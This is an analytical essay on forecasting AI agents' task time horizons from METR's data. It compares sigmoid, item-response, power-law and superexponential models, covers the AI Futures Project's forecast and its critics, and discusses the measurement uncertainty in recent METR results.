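These scores are weak evidence about the curve's shape, as the last row shows. With a very small γ₂, the model in that row is almost the same as a single exponential, so it could have matched METR's 340. It scored more than eight times worse because the researchers fitted the two-part models to results on individual tasks, not to the horizons.

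When both components are sigmoids, the base component reaches its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning component in June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of sigmoids with staggered inflection points grows exponentially at first, keeps rising as one component takes over from another, and levels off after the last. They think scaling improved base models until the cost became prohibitive, and reasoning then kept the curve rising. If so, the exponential continues only if another breakthrough of similar size arrives, and they leave it to experts in the field to estimate the chance of that. The plateau is built into the model, which has only two components, both of which must level off.

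### The prior that two normal distributions imply

For the two-sigmoid model, the researchers gave every parameter a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 10, and allowed only positive slopes. This prior implies a definite prior on the inflection date, although the researchers call it weakly informative.

The date is −δ₂/δ₁, the ratio of two independent normal variables. When both have a mean of zero and the same standard deviation, their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. (Requiring a positive slope changes nothing, because the intercept is equally likely to be positive or negative.) The prior chance that the inflection comes more than *x* units of time after the starting point is

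1/2 − arctan(x)/π

Half of the probability lies within one unit of the starting point. The standard deviation has dropped out, so replacing 10 with 1,000 for both parameters would leave this prior on the date exactly as it was. What matters is where time starts and in what unit it runs. The paper specifies neither, so the choices in this table are only illustrations:

| Time measured in | Range that holds half of the prior | Prior chance of an inflection after 2026 |
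|---|---|---|
| Years from the start of 2019 | start of 2018 to start of 2020 | 4% |
| Years from the start of 2026 | start of 2025 to start of 2027 | 25% |
| Decades from the start of 2019 | start of 2009 to start of 2029 | 29% |

Choosing to count in years does not justify a 4% chance. Sevilla and Erdil found a similar problem in Laplace's rule, where the choice of time unit implicitly changed the prior.

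Data reduce this problem. If the early growth fixes the slope at 1.2 a year, equivalent to doubling every seven months, the remaining prior on the inflection date is a normal distribution around the starting point with a standard deviation of about eight years. This prior has only a weak effect on the estimate, and good data on both sides of an inflection would easily outweigh it. It matters more for the reasoning component, because the estimated inflection is seven months after the last model in the data. A forecaster can avoid the problem by choosing a prior for the inflection date directly and deriving the intercept from it.

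### The horizons that came next

By 20 March 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection, so a curve with its inflection in June 2025 can reach 12 hours only if it was at least at six hours that June. But METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five months later, was 4 hours 49 minutes. Unless the new measurement was far too high, the single sigmoid was out of date within weeks of its publication.

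The measurement was also well above METR's original exponential, which doubled every six to seven months and would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, in 2030. Working back from that point gives a horizon of less than two hours in March 2026. The new horizons therefore support faster growth, which other measures had suggested since 2024, more than they support the original trend.

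They provide less evidence about the two-part model. Its projection stays close to an exponential until July 2026 and then flattens, but METR's original plot ended before that, in May 2026, with Claude Mythos.

Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. They wrote that they did not aim to establish a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. The failure of their sigmoid does not refute their argument about fragility. The sigmoid had a very low error on past data but was wrong almost at once, which is a good reason to distrust close fits of any shape, including exponentials.

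### Four shapes and one record

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), a LessWrong post, tests the same point more systematically. Moss replaced METR's two stages with a single Bayesian item-response model, a type of model used in educational testing. Item-response models use records of which students answered which exam questions correctly to estimate the students' abilities and the questions' difficulty together. Here the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. A task's difficulty increases with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, with a random amount added because some one-hour tasks are much harder than others.

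Moss then modeled ability as growing over time in four ways. Linear growth in ability means exponential growth in the horizon, while quadratic growth makes the horizon superexponential. With a power law, the horizon can grow faster or slower than exponentially, and with a saturating curve it levels off. Moss compared the four by estimating how well each would predict results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about six points on a logarithmic scale, and Moss treats the four fits as equally good.

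| Growth of ability | Average date of a one-month horizon | Average date of a 125-year horizon | 95% interval for the 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | |

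The 125-year time horizon is a possible threshold for an AI system that could fully automate coding. Each interval in the table assumes its own curve shape is correct, so none includes the uncertainty about the shape. To include it, a forecaster has to average over the shapes, and because the data barely favor any of them, the weight on each shape stays close to its prior probability.

Suppose two forecasters agree about every model METR has tested but disagree about how the trend will continue. The first gives 45% to linear growth, 45% to quadratic growth and 10% to saturation. The second gives 80% to linear growth and 10% to each of the others. The linear curve has only about a 2.5% chance of reaching 125 years by the middle of 2031, while the quadratic has about a 90% chance. The first forecaster's overall probability is therefore about 40%, and the second's is about 10%.

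Moss also tried a model in which the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. The posterior for that date hardly moved from the prior, so someone who expected a singularity around 2030 or 2045 before seeing the data would expect it at about the same time afterward.

Moss's saturating curve levels off in ability, which corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon, so the horizon can still multiply many times after the inflection. In the sigmoid of Ge and colleagues, the horizon itself levels off, so it can only double after the inflection. A forecast that AI progress will follow an S-curve therefore has to specify which quantity levels off, as well as the inflection date.

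### What METR's statisticians answered

A METR researcher replied that Moss had used only the newer version of the data, though the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019. The researcher guessed that some of the shapes would fit the earlier years badly, and expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. Moss refitted the models to all the available data, and their scores then differed by at most about three points. All four curves fit the bend around 2024 poorly. Moss did not try a line with a break there, or test how sensitive the results were to the priors.

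The longer exchange was about the 80% horizon, for which Moss distinguishes two meanings. The "typical" horizon is for a task of average difficulty for its length, while the "marginal" horizon is for a task picked at random from all tasks of that length. The marginal horizon is shorter because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. Moss's model estimated a typical horizon of 110 minutes and a marginal horizon of about 5 minutes for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5. METR's published figure was 42 minutes.

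Moss had accused METR of reporting the typical version and so overstating current ability about tenfold. The METR researcher answered that METR's curve is closer to the marginal version, because it fits the results on all tasks of each length, both easy and hard. Moss accepted that the original description was wrong. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model, also using the marginal definition, and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's were so short because the analysis included tasks that no human had finished. The lengths of those tasks are guesses, and Moss's model would treat errors in them as real variation in difficulty.

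Even an error this large matters less for the forecast than the shape of the curve. The gap between 110 and 5 minutes is about 4.5 doublings. At one doubling every 4.3 months, Moss's estimate for the straight line, that gap delays every milestone by about 19 months. The linear and quadratic curves differ by 31 months on when the horizon reaches 125 years, and the difference keeps growing for later milestones.

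Two later analyses also find that the doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, including uncertainty from failed attempts and from tasks with few attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could be wrong too, but this remains untested.

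Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal multiples of human time represent equal progress. They let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI rises with its human length, and found that the relationship is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted held-out results better than METR's approach. They do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. But leading models crossed much of the flat stretch around 2024, so some of the speed-up measured then may reflect how little difficulty rises over that range, which would be a poor reason to expect the curve to keep steepening.

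### Why the horizon might have to become infinite

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects the curve to steepen for reasons that do not depend on how well a steepening curve fits the data. Its April 2025 timelines model forecast when an AI system would match the best programmer at a leading AI company while working much faster and more cheaply. The model gave 45% weight to superexponential growth in the horizon, 45% to exponential growth and 10% to slower growth.

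Their main argument is that the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential if a system that outperforms humans at tasks of every length can be built with a finite amount of computing. METR measures a task by how long it takes a human, so such a system would have no longest task and its horizon would be infinite, which an exponential never reaches. METR's original paper made the same argument.

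The group's second argument is that later doublings should be easier because they rely more on skills the agent already has. Going from one minute to two mostly takes more specialized knowledge, while going from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly takes planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, which an agent capable of a 1,000-year project would have largely mastered.

The model expresses this with one number, *d*. If the first doubling takes a time τ, the second takes τ × d, the third τ × d², and so on. When *d* is below 1, infinitely many doublings take a finite time:

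τ + τd + τd² + … = τ / (1 − d)

The group measures these intervals in effective compute, which amounts to time if effective compute grows steadily. It set *d* to 0.9 at first and later preferred a median of 0.92. The table starts from a 12-hour horizon and a first doubling of 4.3 months, and leaves out any help that AI systems give to research:

| *d* | Time to a one-month horizon | Time to a 125-year horizon | Time to an infinite horizon |
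|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 16 months | 5.1 years | never |
| 0.95 | 15 months | 3.7 years | 7.2 years |
| 0.92 | 15 months | 3.1 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.9 | 14 months | 2.8 years | 3.6 years |

An exponential and a curve with *d* at 0.9 reach a one-month horizon only two months apart. METR says its estimates have typically been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, which is one doubling, or about four months of progress. We therefore could not distinguish the two curves from a single measurement at one month, even though the curve with *d* at 0.9 reaches an infinite horizon two and a half years later.

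The argument from the definition shows only that the curve must eventually leave the straight line if AI surpasses humans at tasks of every length. The model requires more than this, because the departure could come just before AI reaches that point. The AI Futures forecasters think such an abrupt change is unlikely. One of them estimated from his own programming experience that the acceleration would become substantial at task lengths somewhere between weeks and months. None of METR's tasks in early 2026 was longer than 30 hours, so the data then available could not test that estimate.

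The definition of task length can also be disputed. If length meant the number of steps a task requires, some tasks would always be too long for any system, and the horizon would stay finite. The paper replies that nobody has made this alternative precise, and that METR measures length in human time.

### titotal's objections and the reply

In June 2025, titotal published a critique of the model. He showed that many curves fit the past time horizons and argued that the group had put too much weight on the superexponential one. The recent speed-up might be temporary, or it might be the start of a faster exponential.

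He also noticed that the formula τ/(1 − d) does not contain the current horizon. With the other inputs fixed, it predicts the same date for infinite capability whether an AI can now handle tasks of 15 minutes or only 15 billionths of a second. He found that the forecasting model, run backwards, did not match earlier horizons, and he objected to people basing life decisions on a forecast with so little conceptual or empirical support.

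The authors agreed that many curves fit and that the recent acceleration is weak evidence. They had relied more on the conceptual arguments, and after further thought they said the superexponential case deserved a probability above 45%. They traced much of the mismatch with past data to a bug, and fixing it moved the median date nine months later. After they fixed everything titotal and another critic had found, along with a few smaller problems they noticed themselves, one author's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and his probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

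They answered the objection about the missing starting point by saying that the speed of doubling should depend on how capable AI systems already are. A forecaster who assumes a shorter current horizon should therefore also assume that the first doubling takes longer, which shifts the whole curve later. This removes the absurdity, but it requires the forecaster to judge how the difficulty of doubling changes across the entire range of task lengths, including lengths at which nobody has tested a model.

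They defended making the forecast at all by arguing that people cannot avoid acting on some view of the timing. For example, someone who starts law school because AGI is too speculative to consider is acting as if it were far away. This is a good reply to the objection that the inputs are uncertain, but it gives no reason to prefer one value of *d* over another.

METR made the same criticism in a January 2026 note on the limits of its measure. METR accepts that there is a good argument for an eventually infinite horizon and for superexponential growth on the way there, but points out that the AI Futures model is extremely sensitive to *d*, on which there is little data. Changing *d* alone can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. By comparison, fixing the errors that titotal, the other critic and the authors had found moved one author's median by little more than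 two years.

A forecaster can also expect faster growth because AI systems speed up AI research, an effect the AI Futures model includes separately. The strongest evidence so far is METR's finding of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that METR's researchers saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress there. This evidence supports a value of *d* below 1 only indirectly, since faster research would steepen the curve even if every doubling were equally hard.

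### How far the tasks still reach

Longer tasks would provide the most useful evidence about these curves, but they are expensive to build and time. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even the larger suite was nearly saturated, meaning the best models already solved most of it. According to the statistician who replied to Moss, people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions.

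When a model succeeds at most of the available tasks, few failures remain to show where its limit lies. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR gave a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In March, METR showed how much the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 depends on defensible choices:

| Choice | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Months of progress below the published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 11 h 59 min | 0 |
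| Correcting for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 3 |
| Using only tasks that are not public | 7 h 11 min | 3 |
| Both | 5 h 20 min | 5 |

The last column assumes a doubling every 4.3 months. Noise matters because a task with an extreme estimated length is more likely to have been overestimated. The public tasks matter because the model did unusually well on a handful of them that involve improving machine-learning code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR warns that its noise correction is very uncertain, and most of the alternatives stay within the published interval. A five-month error is small when dating a milestone several years away, but it is larger than the differences that would show whether the curve is bending.

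METR's November 2026 results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, says that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, which counts against the general plateau that the two-part model of Ge and colleagues projected would begin in the summer of 2026.

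The results were weaker where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when the criteria for success are vague or success takes months to confirm. If long projects are mostly this kind of work, a curve of any shape fitted to gradable tasks will give dates that are too early.

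Time horizons can differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between the benchmark and real research is growing. He cites internal data from OpenAI, where the length of real tasks that AI systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months at one company is a short record, and staff may give AI systems harder work as the systems improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. But if the gap persists, forecasters will need a separate trend for real work, with its own prior on when that trend might break.
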